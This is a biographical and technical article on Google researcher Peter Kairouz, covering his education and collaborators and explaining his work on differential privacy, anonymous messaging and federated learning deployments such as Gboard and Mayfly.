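# Peter Kairouz: career and research in data privacy and federated learning

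## Education, posts, collaborators and honours

Peter Kairouz is a research scientist at Google who works on training machine-learning models and computing statistics from people's data without exposing what any one person contributed. He studied electrical engineering in Beirut and at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (UIUC), where he took his doctorate in 2016. He then spent about two years at Stanford as a postdoctoral fellow and joined Google in mid-2018. His work repeatedly draws on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about one person, and federated learning, a way of training a shared model across many phones or organisations that keep their raw data.

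Google Research's profile of him, *Peter Kairouz*, still gave his title as Research Scientist on 28 October 2026. The newest publication it listed was a 2026 paper on privacy and security problems in AI agents, with some fifty authors. On his homepage, also titled *Peter Kairouz*, he writes that he "leads research efforts on distributed, privacy-preserving, and robust machine learning". That sentence is a weak guide to what he leads now, because it already appeared in the biography for his February 2020 Stanford talk, *Federated Learning at Google and Beyond*. Neither the Google profile nor the October 2025 version of his homepage lists a higher title or a later employer.

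### From optical fibres to data privacy

Kairouz entered the American University of Beirut in 2006 on a scholarship from the US Agency for International Development and graduated in June 2010 with a Bachelor of Engineering in electrical and computer engineering. He spent the summer of 2009 at the University of Maryland, working on face recognition for large datasets. In August 2010 he moved to UIUC as a research assistant in the Coordinated Science Laboratory.

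According to the CV that Kairouz maintained until about early 2020, he first worked there on multi-input multi-output communication over optical networks, a technique for sending several streams of data at once. He continued this work until December 2012, when he received his first master's degree. In some optical fibres, light can travel along several distinct paths, and each path can in principle carry its own stream. In a 2013 preprint, he and Andrew Singer analysed how much data such a fibre can carry.

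Kairouz spent the summers of 2012 and 2013 at Qualcomm, the wireless technology company in San Diego. In 2012 he worked on variable-length error-correcting codes for LTE, the 4G mobile standard, and in 2013 on how small base stations should set their data rates when neighbouring transmitters interfere. He and his Qualcomm colleagues filed three patent applications on these subjects.

In January 2013, between the two internships, Kairouz stayed in the same laboratory but changed his topic to the mathematics of data privacy and anonymous communication. The new topic was closer to communications engineering than it looks. Communications engineers study how much information survives a noisy channel, and privacy theorists add noise deliberately and study how little is enough. In his doctoral thesis, *The Fundamental Limits of Statistical Data Privacy*, Kairouz (2016) describes the task in nearly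 those terms, as a search for procedures that randomize "just enough" to keep the released data useful.

### Differential privacy and its local version

Suppose the maker of a phone keyboard wants to publish how many of its users have typed a new slang word. An exact count is risky, because someone who knows everyone else's answer can subtract and learn the last person's. The maker therefore passes the data through a mechanism, meaning a randomized procedure that turns private data into a released output. Call the mechanism M, and take two databases D₀ and D₁ that are identical except that one person's data is present in one and absent from the other. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

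P(M(D₀) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D₁) ∈ S) + δ.

The number ε is the privacy loss, and δ is a small allowance for outputs that break the limit ε sets. When δ is zero and ε is 0.1, any published figure is at most about 1.11 times as likely with a given user's data as without it. The bound also holds in reverse, because the two databases are interchangeable. An observer therefore learns almost nothing about whether that user took part. At ε = 5 the permitted factor is about 148, and the formal guarantee is weak. The guarantee holds whatever else the observer already knows. This is its main advantage over deleting names from a dataset, which, as Kairouz recounts, did not stop Latanya Sweeney from matching "anonymized" Massachusetts health records to the voter roll in 1997.

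This arrangement assumes that users trust the keyboard maker with their true answers. Local differential privacy removes the need for that trust by having each phone randomize its answer before sending it. The same inequality must hold between any two answers one person could have given. In a simple scheme, the phone reports the truth with probability 3/4 and the opposite with probability 1/4. A "yes" is then three times as likely from someone who typed the word as from someone who did not, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1, and δ is zero. No single report proves what its user typed, but the company can still estimate the fraction p of users who typed the word, because the expected share of "yes" reports is 1/4 + p/2.

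This scheme makes the count less accurate. With 10,000 phones, the estimate is typically off by about 87 people. If a trusted company counted exactly and added noise once, drawn from the usual Laplace distribution, its count would be off by about 1.3 people at the same ε. Much of Kairouz's later work tries to narrow that gap without asking users to trust the company.

### Illinois, Stanford and Google

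Pramod Viswanath and Sewoong Oh, both professors at UIUC, advised Kairouz's doctorate. Viswanath chaired the committee, and the other members were Oh, Nikita Borisov, Bruce Hajek and Rayadurgam Srikant. Kairouz received the doctorate in May 2016, together with a second master's degree, this one in applied mathematics.

By then he knew some of his future colleagues at Google. He spent the summer of 2015 as an intern at the company in Seattle, working on privacy-preserving machine learning, and in 2016 he published a paper on statistics under local privacy with two Google researchers, Kallista Bonawitz and Daniel Ramage. In his thesis he thanks both of them and their colleague Brendan McMahan. To illustrate local privacy, he describes an Android user who would like better word suggestions but worries about how much Google could learn from the typing.

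Dexter (2015) reported in a UIUC news article, *Kairouz presented with Sigmetrics Best Paper Award*, that Kairouz hoped to build a truly anonymous messaging app and was exploring whether it could become a startup. His CV and homepage list no such company.

He went instead to Stanford's Information Systems Laboratory, from September 2016 to mid-2018. The Center for Science of Information's alumni page, *Peter Kairouz*, lists him in both electrical engineering and civil and environmental engineering, with Ayfer Özgür as his adviser. The fellowship combined his two earlier interests. With Özgür and her student Huseyin Inan, he studied how very large numbers of low-power devices can share a radio channel. With others, he worked on privacy methods designed for particular kinds of data, including readings from smart electricity meters.

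Google hired Kairouz in mid-2018 to work on federated learning and differential privacy. McMahan's team had introduced federated learning in 2016, according to *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google.

In its original form, federated learning works in rounds. To improve next-word prediction on a phone keyboard, a server sends the current model to a batch of phones. Each phone adjusts its copy using the text its owner has typed and returns only the adjustment. The server averages the adjustments into a new model and starts the next round, so the typed text never leaves the phones. The participants can also be organisations, such as hospitals with medical records. In a conference talk, *Federated Learning and Analytics at Google and Beyond*, Kairouz pairs the method with federated analytics, which aims to compute statistics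 across many devices and may not involve training a model.

Keeping the text on the phone gives weaker protection than the inequality above, because an adjustment computed from someone's messages can still carry traces of them. In the abstract of *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), Hubert Eichner, Kairouz and their co-authors write that basic federated systems do not necessarily include differential privacy and offer limited protection against a malicious operator. They add that engineers who wanted differential privacy had to either put excessive noise on every device's update or trust the operator to add the noise honestly.

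In 2024 Kairouz and five co-authors, including McMahan and Ramage, proposed a new definition of federated learning based on participants' control over their data and over the programs allowed to use it. As Daly and colleagues explain, the definition no longer specifies which work happens on the phone and which on the server.

### Collaborators

As of April 2025, the computer-science bibliography dblp listed 53 conference papers and 25 journal items under *Peter Kairouz*. His thesis is the only single-author work in that list. The spans below come from the same list.

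| Collaborator | Connection | Joint publications |
|---|---|---|
| Sewoong Oh | Doctoral adviser, UIUC | 2014–2017, 2023–2024 |
| Pramod Viswanath | Doctoral adviser, UIUC | 2014–2017 |
| Giulia Fanti | Fellow doctoral student, at UC Berkeley | 2015–2017 |
| Ayfer Özgür | Postdoctoral adviser, Stanford | 2017–2023 |
| Lalitha Sankar | Professor, Arizona State University | 2017–2022 |
| Kallista Bonawitz | Google | 2016–2024 |
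| Daniel Ramage | Google | 2016–2025 |
| Brendan McMahan | Google | 2019–2024 |

Kairouz's longest collaboration is with Oh. It produced the theory of his doctoral years, lapsed after 2017 and resumed in 2023 with work on measuring leakage from trained models. Oh also co-wrote the 2026 paper on AI agents. Viswanath and Fanti no longer appear as co-authors after the last papers from Illinois. Özgür and Sankar kept writing with Kairouz for years after he left Stanford, so his academic work on theory continued alongside his work on systems at Google.

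Kairouz's closest ties at Google are to the group that built federated learning. Ramage has worked there since 2011, according to Google Research's *Daniel Ramage*. He was a Research Director by October 2026 (byline of the Google Research post *Toward provably private learning from federated data*). The table's start date for Kairouz's work with McMahan is slightly late, since Kairouz's CV lists a joint preprint from December 2018.

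Kairouz has also written papers with much larger groups. A 2021 survey of federated learning lists more than fifty authors, with McMahan and Kairouz first. A 2024 paper on machine unlearning, the attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data, has more than thirty. His individual contribution to these papers is hard to establish from outside.

### Honours, teaching and service

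All the honours Kairouz lists date from his student years. They are the Beirut prizes, which include a Distinguished Graduate Award in 2010, and four later honours.

Kairouz received the Roberto Padovani Scholarship from Qualcomm in December 2012. The company gives it to research interns for technical excellence, and he was chosen from a field of nearly 200 that summer, according to Eselevsky (2012) in *Kairouz receives Roberto Padovani Scholarship from Qualcomm*. Two years later, he and Fanti were finalists for the Qualcomm Innovation Fellowship. He dates this to December 2014 on his CV and to 2015 on his homepage, probably because the fellowship's name includes the later year.

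Kairouz's most important research award is the Best Paper Award at SIGMETRICS 2015, the Association for Computing Machinery's main conference on measuring and modelling computer systems. Fanti, Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath won it for a paper on hiding who started a message in a social network. The conference took place in Portland, Oregon, on 16–18 June 2015, according to SoS-VO's *International Conferences*, a digest of security research.

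The fourth is UIUC's Harold L. Olesen Award for undergraduate teaching, which Kairouz dates to January 2016. The ECE ILLINOIS department's own list, *Harold L. Olesen Undergraduate Teaching Award*, includes him and two others under 2016–2017. Undergraduates nominate candidates, every student in the nominee's class receives a rating form, and a committee that includes student representatives chooses the winner. His lists end with this award, and Google's profile of him includes no later prize.

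As a graduate assistant at the University of Illinois, Kairouz taught courses in probability and digital signal processing. He also helped develop *Making Sense of Big Data*, which Damery (2014), in *ECE ILLINOIS offers first Big Data class for undergrads*, described as the department's first course on big data. By spring 2016, he and Viswanath were the instructors for its ten lectures on social network analytics, according to the university's *ECE398BD* (2016) course page.

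He has since supervised students without holding a faculty post. Kairouz lists eight on his CV, from UIUC, Stanford and elsewhere, with two Google interns in the summer of 2019: Ziteng Sun of Cornell, who worked on attacks against federated learning, and Wennan Zhu of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, who worked on private federated analytics. Both went on to write papers with him regularly, Zhu until 2023 and Sun until at least 2024.

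He returned to communications engineering as an editor. In 2021 and 2022, he and Özgür were among the nine editors who signed the introductions to six issues of the *IEEE Journal on Selected Areas in Communications* on machine learning in communications and networks. He has also served on the programme committees of the main machine-learning conferences, including NeurIPS and ICML, and helped organise a Google workshop on federated learning and analytics in summer 2019.

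## Proofs about the limits of privacy: the doctoral and postdoctoral work

In his doctoral thesis, Kairouz complains that differentially private data was often "too random" to be useful, and that most researchers added Laplace noise without showing that it suited the task. He asks which mechanism keeps the most useful information for a given application and a fixed ε. He studies this question for a trusted institution publishing statistics, individuals randomizing their own data before sending it, and several parties jointly computing a function of their private data. In all three settings, he finds that the best mechanisms share a stepped structure, which he calls a staircase.

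### Staircase mechanisms under local privacy

A local mechanism is a table of probabilities, with a row for each possible true answer and a column for each possible report. The entry Q(y|x) is the probability that someone whose answer is x sends the report y. Local differential privacy requires that no entry be more than e^ε times any other entry in the same column.

Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2014), in *Extremal Mechanisms for Local Differential Privacy*, prove that there is always an optimal table in which any two entries in the same column are either equal or differ by a factor of exactly e^ε, the most this rule allows. Each column therefore has at most two distinct values. The result covers a broad class of utility measures, including mutual information and the f-divergences, which measure how well an analyst can tell two candidate populations apart. These measures are convex, so a blend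 of two mechanisms is never more useful than the better of the two. An optimal mechanism can therefore always be found at a corner of the permitted set, where the privacy constraints bind.

With k possible answers there are 2^k column patterns, and finding the best combination of them is a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem. The problem quickly becomes too large to solve as k grows, since four answers give 16 patterns and twenty give more than a million. Kairouz and his advisers therefore looked for simple mechanisms that come close to the optimum.

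One of them, randomized response, extends the yes-or-no scheme from the keyboard example to k possible answers. A person sends the true answer with probability e^ε/(k − 1 + e^ε) and each other answer with probability 1/(k − 1 + e^ε). For a survey question with four possible answers and e^ε = 3, these probabilities are 1/2 and 1/6. Their ratio is 3, so ε is again about 1.1. If a fraction p of people hold a certain answer, its expected share of the reports is 1/6 + p/3, so a 30% share suggests that 40% of people hold that answer.

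Randomized response is optimal when ε is large (low privacy) and the analyst wants to maximize the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which determines how fast the analyst's error rate falls as reports accumulate. At high privacy, a cruder scheme called the binary mechanism is best for every f-divergence. Each person works out which of the two candidate populations their answer fits better and sends only that one bit, truthfully with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). A report can carry very little information when the noise is heavy, and the binary mechanism uses all of it to distinguish the two populations.

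The binary mechanism has the practical drawback that its users must know the two candidate populations in advance, which randomized response does not require. The values of ε at which each mechanism becomes optimal also depend on the populations. For the range in between, Kairouz and colleagues suggest using whichever of the two does better. In simulations of 100 randomly generated cases with six possible answers, this choice always kept at least 70% of the best achievable divergence, and with twelve answers at least 55%. Their proven bound for the binary mechanism alone is much weaker.

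Even the best mechanism loses a lot of information when privacy is strong. For small ε, n reports are only about as informative as ε²n unprotected ones, up to a constant factor. At ε = 0.1, a million respondents give the analyst roughly as much information as ten thousand would without privacy.

Later authors have built on the staircase result. *Factorization by extremal privacy mechanisms* (2025) shows that any local mechanism splits into two successive steps, one of which is a staircase mechanism. For the problem of telling two populations apart, *Sort, Partition, Randomize* (2026) narrows the search further by showing that it is enough to sort the answers by how strongly they favour one population, cut the sorted list into consecutive groups and randomize over the groups. Both simple mechanisms fit this pattern, since the binary mechanism uses two groups and randomized response puts every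 answer in its own group.

### Staircase noise and a conjecture about it

The name "staircase" comes from work on the setting with a trusted publisher, done before Kairouz was involved. Geng and Viswanath (2012), in *The Optimal Mechanism in Differential Privacy*, asked what noise a publisher should add to a single number. The answer depends on the number's sensitivity Δ, the most that one person's data can change it. For a count, Δ is 1.

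The probability density of Laplace noise falls smoothly on either side of zero, while that of the optimal noise stays flat and then drops by a factor of e^ε, once in every interval of length Δ. For a count at ε = 1, the average error is 1 with Laplace noise and 0.96 with the best staircase noise. At ε = 5, the errors are 0.20 and 0.083. The improvement is large only where the privacy guarantee is weak. In *The Staircase Mechanism in Differential Privacy*, Geng, Kairouz and colleagues (2015) nevertheless recommend using staircase noise wherever Laplace noise is used, because it is never worse at the same ε.

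Publishers often release many numbers at once, such as the bars of a histogram. In a 2013 follow-up, *The Optimal Mechanism in Differential Privacy: Multidimensional Setting*, Geng and Viswanath had shown that the best noise for two numbers is a joint staircase, whose density depends only on the sum of the absolute errors. Adding separate staircase noise to each number is worse, because the two releases must share the privacy budget. Geng and Viswanath conjectured that the joint staircase is optimal for any number of dimensions. The conjecture is now usually named after the 2015 paper's four authors.

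Kulesza, Suresh and Wang proved this conjecture in *General Staircase Mechanisms for Optimal Differential Privacy* (2025), as part of a result for arbitrary norms, which are ways of measuring the size of a list of errors. Melbourne, Diaz and Asoodeh later presented the main theorem of *Optimality of Staircase Mechanisms for Vector Queries under Differential Privacy* (2026) as the resolution of the same conjecture.

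The 2026 paper extends the result to any cost that rises with the norm, such as the probability that the error exceeds a threshold. Its proof has two main steps:

1. Take any noise that satisfies the privacy constraint and rearrange its density so that it is symmetric around zero and falls with distance. The constraint still holds and the expected cost does not rise.
2. Narrow the remaining candidates to a convex family whose corners are exactly the staircase distributions. The expected cost is linear over this family, so one of the corners minimizes it.

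Melbourne and colleagues also compared the two kinds of noise numerically. Staircase noise outperformed Laplace noise throughout, with a wider margin at large ε and in fewer dimensions.

Both theorems measure sensitivity and error with the same norm, so neither covers a case that Geng and Viswanath had simulated in two dimensions. They had guessed that the staircase might be optimal more widely, and their simulations suggested that it also minimizes the squared Euclidean error when sensitivity is a sum of absolute changes.

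### How privacy loss adds up

A privacy guarantee for one release gives little assurance about a hundred releases from the same data. If each has privacy loss ε, adding the losses bounds the total at 100ε. This bound is valid but usually far too high.

To find the true limit, Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, treat privacy as a guessing game, an approach they take from earlier work by Larry Wasserman and Shuheng Zhou. An attacker sees a mechanism's output and guesses whether a certain person's data is in the database. The attacker can raise a false alarm, with probability P_FA, or miss the person, with probability P_MD. A mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private exactly when every guessing strategy satisfies

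P_FA + e^ε · P_MD ≥ 1 − δ,

together with the same inequality with the two errors swapped. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, an attacker who keeps both error rates equal is wrong at least 47.5% of the time, barely better than a coin toss.

The proof uses a 1953 theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. It implies that if an attacker who sees output X can achieve every pair of error rates available from output Y, the attacker can generate Y from X by adding randomness. For each ε and δ, Kairouz and his advisers construct a single worst-case mechanism from which an attacker could generate the output of any other permitted mechanism. An attacker who sees 100 outputs of the worst-case mechanism therefore does at least as well as one who sees 100 outputs of other permitted mechanisms. This gives an upper limit on the total loss, which is exact because the worst-case mechanism is itself permitted. The limit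 holds even if the attacker chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers.

This limit is lower than the sum of the individual losses because the losses partly cancel. When δ is zero, the worst-case mechanism is randomized response on one bit. At ε = 0.1, each output shifts the attacker's odds by a factor of e^0.1, toward the truth with probability 52.5% and away from it otherwise. After 100 outputs, the total loss averages about 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 1. It reaches 10 only if all 100 outputs point toward the truth, which has a probability of about 10⁻²⁸. Allowing a small total δ lets the analyst disregard such events.

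The following bounds apply to 100 uses, each with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, when the total δ is 10⁻⁶.

| Method | Bound on total ε |
|---|---|
| Simple addition | 10 |
| Advanced bound by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues (2010) | 6.3 |
| Closed formula in the composition paper | 5.8 |
| Exact theorem | 4.8 |

The closed formula exists because the exact expression is awkward to evaluate. For these values it reads

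kε(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) + ε√(2k ln(1/δ)),

where k is the number of uses and δ the total allowance. The 2010 bound has the same square-root term, which contributes 5.26 here, but lacks the division by e^ε + 1. That division cuts the other term from 1.05 to 0.50.

The limit is exact in the sense that nobody who knows only ε and δ for each use can improve it, though someone who knows more about the mechanism often can. According to *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026), later authors obtained tighter totals by adding a second constraint on each mechanism, or by approximating the total loss in the manner of the central limit theorem. Tighter totals matter most in model training, where an algorithm may use the same data thousands of times.

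Kairouz and colleagues also argued that the popular Gaussian noise has no special advantage for repeated queries, because Laplace or staircase noise of similar variance gives the same guarantee. That holds for their bounds but not for the exact optimum. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) explains that staircase noise stops being optimal once many releases accumulate. Gaussian noise is the best choice when each person's influence is small and noise is judged by squared error.

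The simulation argument also settles a basic case of joint computation, in which several parties each hold one private bit, independent of the others, and each wants to compute some function of all the bits. The best protocol is for every party to randomize its bit once and publish the result. Exchanging more messages cannot make anyone's answer more accurate at the same privacy level. In his thesis, Kairouz shows that interaction can help when parties hold more than one bit.

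### Hiding who started a message

The prize-winning paper with Fanti concerns a different kind of privacy, hiding who wrote a message. Anonymous messaging apps of the time, such as Secret and Whisper, kept authorship records on central servers, where they could be stolen by hackers or subpoenaed. *Spy vs. Spy* (Fanti, Kairouz and colleagues, 2014) considers a service without a central server, in which messages pass from friend to friend.

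Removing the server is not enough to hide a message's author. If everyone forwards the message at about the same speed, it spreads evenly in all directions and the author sits near the centre of the people who have it. An observer who knows the friendship network and sees who has received the message can then locate the author to within a few steps.

Their protocol, adaptive diffusion, moves the centre away from the author. Suppose that everyone has three contacts and the network has no loops.

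1. The author sends the message to one randomly chosen contact, who becomes the "virtual source".
2. The virtual source forwards it to their other two contacts. Four people now have the message, with the virtual source in the middle.
3. With probability 1/3 the virtual source keeps the role. Otherwise they hand it to one of the two contacts who did not pass it to them.
4. The message spreads until the group is again symmetric around whoever holds the role. Ten people now have it.

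Three of those ten are one step from the virtual source and six are two steps away. The author is one step away with probability 1/3, shared among three people, and two steps away with probability 2/3, shared among six. Each of the nine is therefore the author with probability 1/9. The protocol repeats the last two steps, adjusting the probability of keeping the role so that everyone except the current virtual source remains equally likely to be the author. Reaching a given number of people takes at most twice as long as with immediate forwarding.

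The proof holds on infinite regular trees, which are networks without loops in which everyone has the same number of contacts. It also assumes that the observer has a single snapshot that shows who has the message, but not when or from whom they got it. The paper's example is a government agent who sees who turned up at a protest that the message announced.

Real networks are finite, contain loops and vary in how many contacts people have. This variation helps the observer, because someone with few contacts is more likely to pass the virtual source role to any particular one of them. The observer therefore has more reason to suspect people whose path to the centre runs through poorly connected users. In experiments on a sample of the Facebook network the protocol still hid the author well, but no theorem guarantees this.

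In a longer follow-up, *Hiding the Rumor Source*, Fanti, Kairouz and colleagues (2015) also consider spies, who are harder to defeat than an observer with a snapshot. Spies join the network and record when each message arrives and from whom. Adaptive diffusion needs control messages to coordinate the spread, and these are harmless against a snapshot but can give information to spies. Fanti and colleagues therefore use different versions of the protocol for different observers. They also assume that every user is willing to forward the message and that nobody is monitoring the underlying network traffic.

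### Testing the theory against Google's system

*Discrete Distribution Estimation under Local Privacy* (Kairouz, Bonawitz and Ramage, 2016) applies the local theory to a task Google already performed. It examines how best to estimate the share of users who hold each of k possible values, and compares randomized response with RAPPOR, the system Google used in Chrome to monitor malware that changed users' homepage settings.

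In the simplest version of RAPPOR, each device writes a string of k bits, with a 1 at the position of its value and 0 elsewhere. It then flips each bit independently with probability 1/(1 + e^(ε/2)) and sends the whole string, whereas randomized response sends a single value.

The paper's formulas give how many times more users each method needs to match the squared error of a survey without privacy. They apply to the worst case, in which all values are equally common.

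| Possible values | ε | Randomized response | RAPPOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.1 | 9 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 251,000 | 3,200 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 4 | 35 |

With a thousand possible values and ε = 1.1, randomized response almost never reports the true value and is practically useless, while RAPPOR still works but needs a lot of data. At ε = 6.9, randomized response reports the true value half the time and is much more accurate than RAPPOR. In general, RAPPOR is within a constant factor of the best possible method at high privacy but not at low privacy, and the reverse holds for randomized response. With only two possible values, randomized response is optimal at every ε.

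Services often cannot list every possible value in advance, for example when users type web addresses. Kairouz and colleagues then divide users into groups and give each group its own hash function, which maps any text to one of a small number of codes. Each user's device applies randomized response to the code. This variant matched or beat RAPPOR over a wide range of privacy levels, but only in simulations. Two years later, Min Ye and Alexander Barg published a scheme that generalizes both methods. *Locally Differentially-Private Randomized Response for Discrete Distribution Learning* (2018) describes this scheme as within a constant factor of optimal at medium to high privacy.

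### Mechanisms learned by competing neural networks

At Stanford, Kairouz also worked on a looser kind of protection that keeps the data more useful. He, Sankar, Chong Huang, Xiao Chen and Ram Rajagopal described it in *Context-Aware Generative Adversarial Privacy* (2017). One neural network, the privatizer, alters the data before release. Another, the adversary, is trained to infer a chosen secret from the altered data. The two networks are trained against each other, with a limit on how much the privatizer can distort the data so that it stays useful.

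The gain in utility comes from knowing the context. A differentially private mechanism must work for any data and any observer, so it adds noise even where the data reveals nothing sensitive. A trained privatizer can learn which features reveal the secret and mainly distort those. With electricity readings, it might blur the patterns that show when someone is at home and leave the monthly total nearly intact. Kairouz and his coauthors tested the method on two simple statistical models for which they could work out the best mechanism by hand, and the trained networks matched it.

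In return, the method gives up the worst-case guarantee that ε provides. Its protection depends on the population that supplied the training data and on the kind of adversary the designers assumed. An observer with outside information, or with a better inference method than the trained adversary, may recover more of the secret, with no guaranteed limit on how much. The protection is also an average over the population, so a person with unusual data can be far more exposed than average.

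## Algorithms and deployed systems at Google

### Two overviews of federated learning

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a survey by more than fifty authors from 25 institutions, grew out of the workshop that Kairouz helped organise at Google's Seattle office in June 2019. Kairouz and McMahan conceived, coordinated and edited it. Under its definition of federated learning, a central server coordinates the participants, called clients, and each client keeps its raw data and sends only "focused updates intended for immediate aggregation", which contain as little information as the task allows. The definition excludes peer-to-peer schemes that have no server.

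According to the survey, this arrangement provides "no formal guarantee of privacy", because a server can sometimes work out a training example from the model it sent and the adjustment it received. Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, later demonstrated such attacks on Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. They recovered typed words with high accuracy, and often whole sentences, even when the phone itself added some noise.

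Five years after the workshop, Kairouz and Zheng Xu coordinated a much shorter reassessment by six Google researchers, *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024). It gave practical reasons for replacing the survey's definition with the one based on participants' control over their data. Phones could train models of only about 10 to 20 million parameters, far smaller than a large language model, and coordinating thousands of unreliable phones in each round caused constant failures. Users also had no way to check what the server did, and the paper reports no progress on this between 2017 and 2024. The new definition also covered a design Google was already developing, in which phones upload encrypted data.

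### DP-FTRL: private training without random sampling

To train a model with differential privacy, engineers limit how much any one phone can change the model and add noise to hide the phone's remaining influence. The standard algorithm, DP-SGD, adds fresh noise in every round. It works best when each round uses a uniformly random sample of phones, because an observer then cannot tell whether a given phone took part. With 1,000 phones drawn at random from a million, the noise in that round can be up to 1,000 times smaller for the same privacy guarantee.

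Google cannot draw such a sample because a phone takes part only when it is idle, charging and on an unmetered connection, so the set of available phones changes with the time of day and their owners' habits. In 2020 Kairouz and four co-authors proposed that phones choose their own check-in times at random, but this could still require each phone to track how far training had progressed.

Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues (2021), in *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling*, avoided the problem with an algorithm called DP-FTRL. It uses the fact that each new model can be computed from the running total of all adjustments so far. The server therefore needs an accurate running total, and the individual rounds matter less. DP-FTRL obtains this total from a binary tree, a technique that Cynthia Dwork and others had developed for data that arrives over time:

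1. Each phone shrinks its adjustment if it exceeds a fixed size. The server sums the round's adjustments and places the sum at a leaf of the tree.
2. Each node above the leaves holds the sum of the two nodes below it, so higher nodes cover 2, 4, 8 or more rounds. The server adds noise to each node once.
3. To find the total after a given round, the server combines the fewest nodes that cover all rounds so far. After six rounds it needs two nodes, one for rounds 1–4 and one for rounds 5–6.
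4. The server computes the next model from this noisy total and sends it to the next group of phones.

If training lasts 1,024 rounds and each phone takes part once, a phone's adjustment enters 11 nodes of the tree: one leaf and the ten nodes above it. Privacy losses accumulate over these 11 releases, as in Kairouz's composition theorem, so each node needs 11 units of noise variance, where one unit is the variance needed for a single release. The total of the first 1,023 rounds uses ten nodes, so its variance is 110 units. Independent noise needs only one unit per round, but it accumulates to 1,023 units over the same period. The typical error is therefore about three times smaller with the tree. Early in training the tree can be worse (11 units against one after the first round), and it is consistently better only from round 64.

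The guarantee holds even if an attacker chooses the order in which the phones arrive. It weakens when phones return for further rounds, since their data then enters more nodes and can enter the same node repeatedly. The authors miscalculated this effect for one variant of the algorithm in the conference version of the paper and published a correction. In their experiments on image classification and next-word prediction, DP-FTRL beat DP-SGD without random sampling at every privacy level, but beat DP-SGD with random sampling only at larger values of ε. The correction raised that threshold for long training runs.

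### Secure aggregation and noise added on the phone

DP-FTRL limits what the finished model reveals, but the server that runs it can still see each phone's adjustment. Secure aggregation hides the adjustments by having phones add random masks that cancel in the sum. Suppose three phones hold the numbers 5, 7 and 9 and count modulo 100, so that 100 becomes 0. They add masks of 40, 85 and 75, which sum to 200, or 0 modulo 100, and send 45, 92 and 84. Each number looks random to the server, but together they add up to 221, or 21 modulo 100, which is the correct sum.

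*The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (Kairouz, Liu and Steinke, 2021) describes a method in which each phone adds a little noise before masking, because an exact sum can still expose someone. Secure aggregation works only with whole numbers, which model adjustments and ordinary Gaussian noise are not. Each phone therefore limits the size of its adjustment, scales it and rounds it at random, so that 42.3 becomes 43 with probability 30% and 42 otherwise. It then adds noise from a discrete Gaussian, a bell curve restricted to whole numbers, and applies its mask. With 10,000 phones, the noise in the sum is 100 times larger than the noise from any one phone, so it can protect everyone even when one phone's noise is too small to protect anyone. The sum of discrete Gaussians is not exactly a discrete Gaussian, and much of the proof shows that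 the difference is negligible. In experiments, 16 bits per value were enough to nearly match the accuracy of a trusted server that adds the noise itself.

This result was harder to achieve on real phones. Google used distributed noise to train the Android model that predicts which text a user wants to select. Daly and colleagues reported in 2024 that the noise was too small for a meaningful formal guarantee without random sampling, so engineers checked the model only with privacy audits, which estimate leakage by experiment. DP-FTRL could give such a guarantee, but its noise depends on earlier rounds and is therefore difficult to spread across phones. For its keyboard, Google let the server add the noise.

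### Gboard

Kairouz and seven co-authors reported in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2023) that Google had trained and launched more than twenty keyboard models with DP-FTRL. By then, every next-word prediction neural network in Gboard had a differential privacy guarantee, and Google required one for all future Gboard language models.

The paper states most guarantees as ρ, the privacy loss under a related definition, zero-concentrated differential privacy. A smaller ρ means stronger privacy, and ρ can be converted to ε for a given δ. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, a ρ of 0.32 corresponds to an ε of about 5, and 0.89 to about 9. The changes below were measured in live tests against the models then in use.

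| Next-word model | Previous model | Change in accuracy | Change in suggestions picked | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German (Germany) | Word-sequence statistics | +12.49% | +8.28% | 0.48 |
| Portuguese (Portugal) | Word-sequence statistics | +7.82% | +3.99% | 1.86 |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | Neural, no privacy guarantee | +0.29% | +0.18% | 0.45 |
| English (India) | Neural, no privacy guarantee | +0.40% | +0.19% | 1.14 |
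| English (US) | Neural, no privacy guarantee | +0.11% | −0.39% | 1.31 |
| English (US), with secure aggregation | Neural, no privacy guarantee | +0.15% | −0.30% | 0.25 |

The German and European Portuguese gains come mainly from replacing an older kind of model. The other rows are a better guide to how privacy affects accuracy, and they show almost no loss. They do not isolate that effect, however, because Google also pretrained the new models on public web text, which may have offset some of the accuracy lost to noise.

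The guarantees depend heavily on the number of users. Each round needed at least 6,500 phones, so phones in a small population had to take part again sooner and more often. The European Portuguese model drew on about 0.8 million devices and has a much weaker guarantee than the Brazilian one, which drew on 16.6 million. The stronger guarantee in the last row comes from shorter training and less frequent participation (at most two rounds per phone instead of seven). Secure aggregation hid the individual adjustments in that run but slowed training noticeably.

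Daly and colleagues reported that by 2024 the number of models had passed thirty, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69. The permitted factor e^ε is about 2.7 at the lower end and close to 900,000 at the upper end, where the formal guarantee is very weak. These are upper limits, and actual leakage may be far lower. They cover everything a device contributed during training, a stricter standard than protecting a single message.

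### Mayfly and the meaning of a weekly guarantee

Google also uses federated analytics to help cities estimate their transport emissions. The data come from people who have opted in to Google Maps Timeline, which records their trips. *Mayfly* (Bian, Cheu et al., 2024), also co-authored by Kairouz, describes the system that computes these statistics. The system produced over 4 million statistics from more than 500 million devices, with ε = 2 per device per week. There are so many statistics because the system measures trips, distance and duration separately for each combination of about 50,000 regions, nine modes of travel and three directions.

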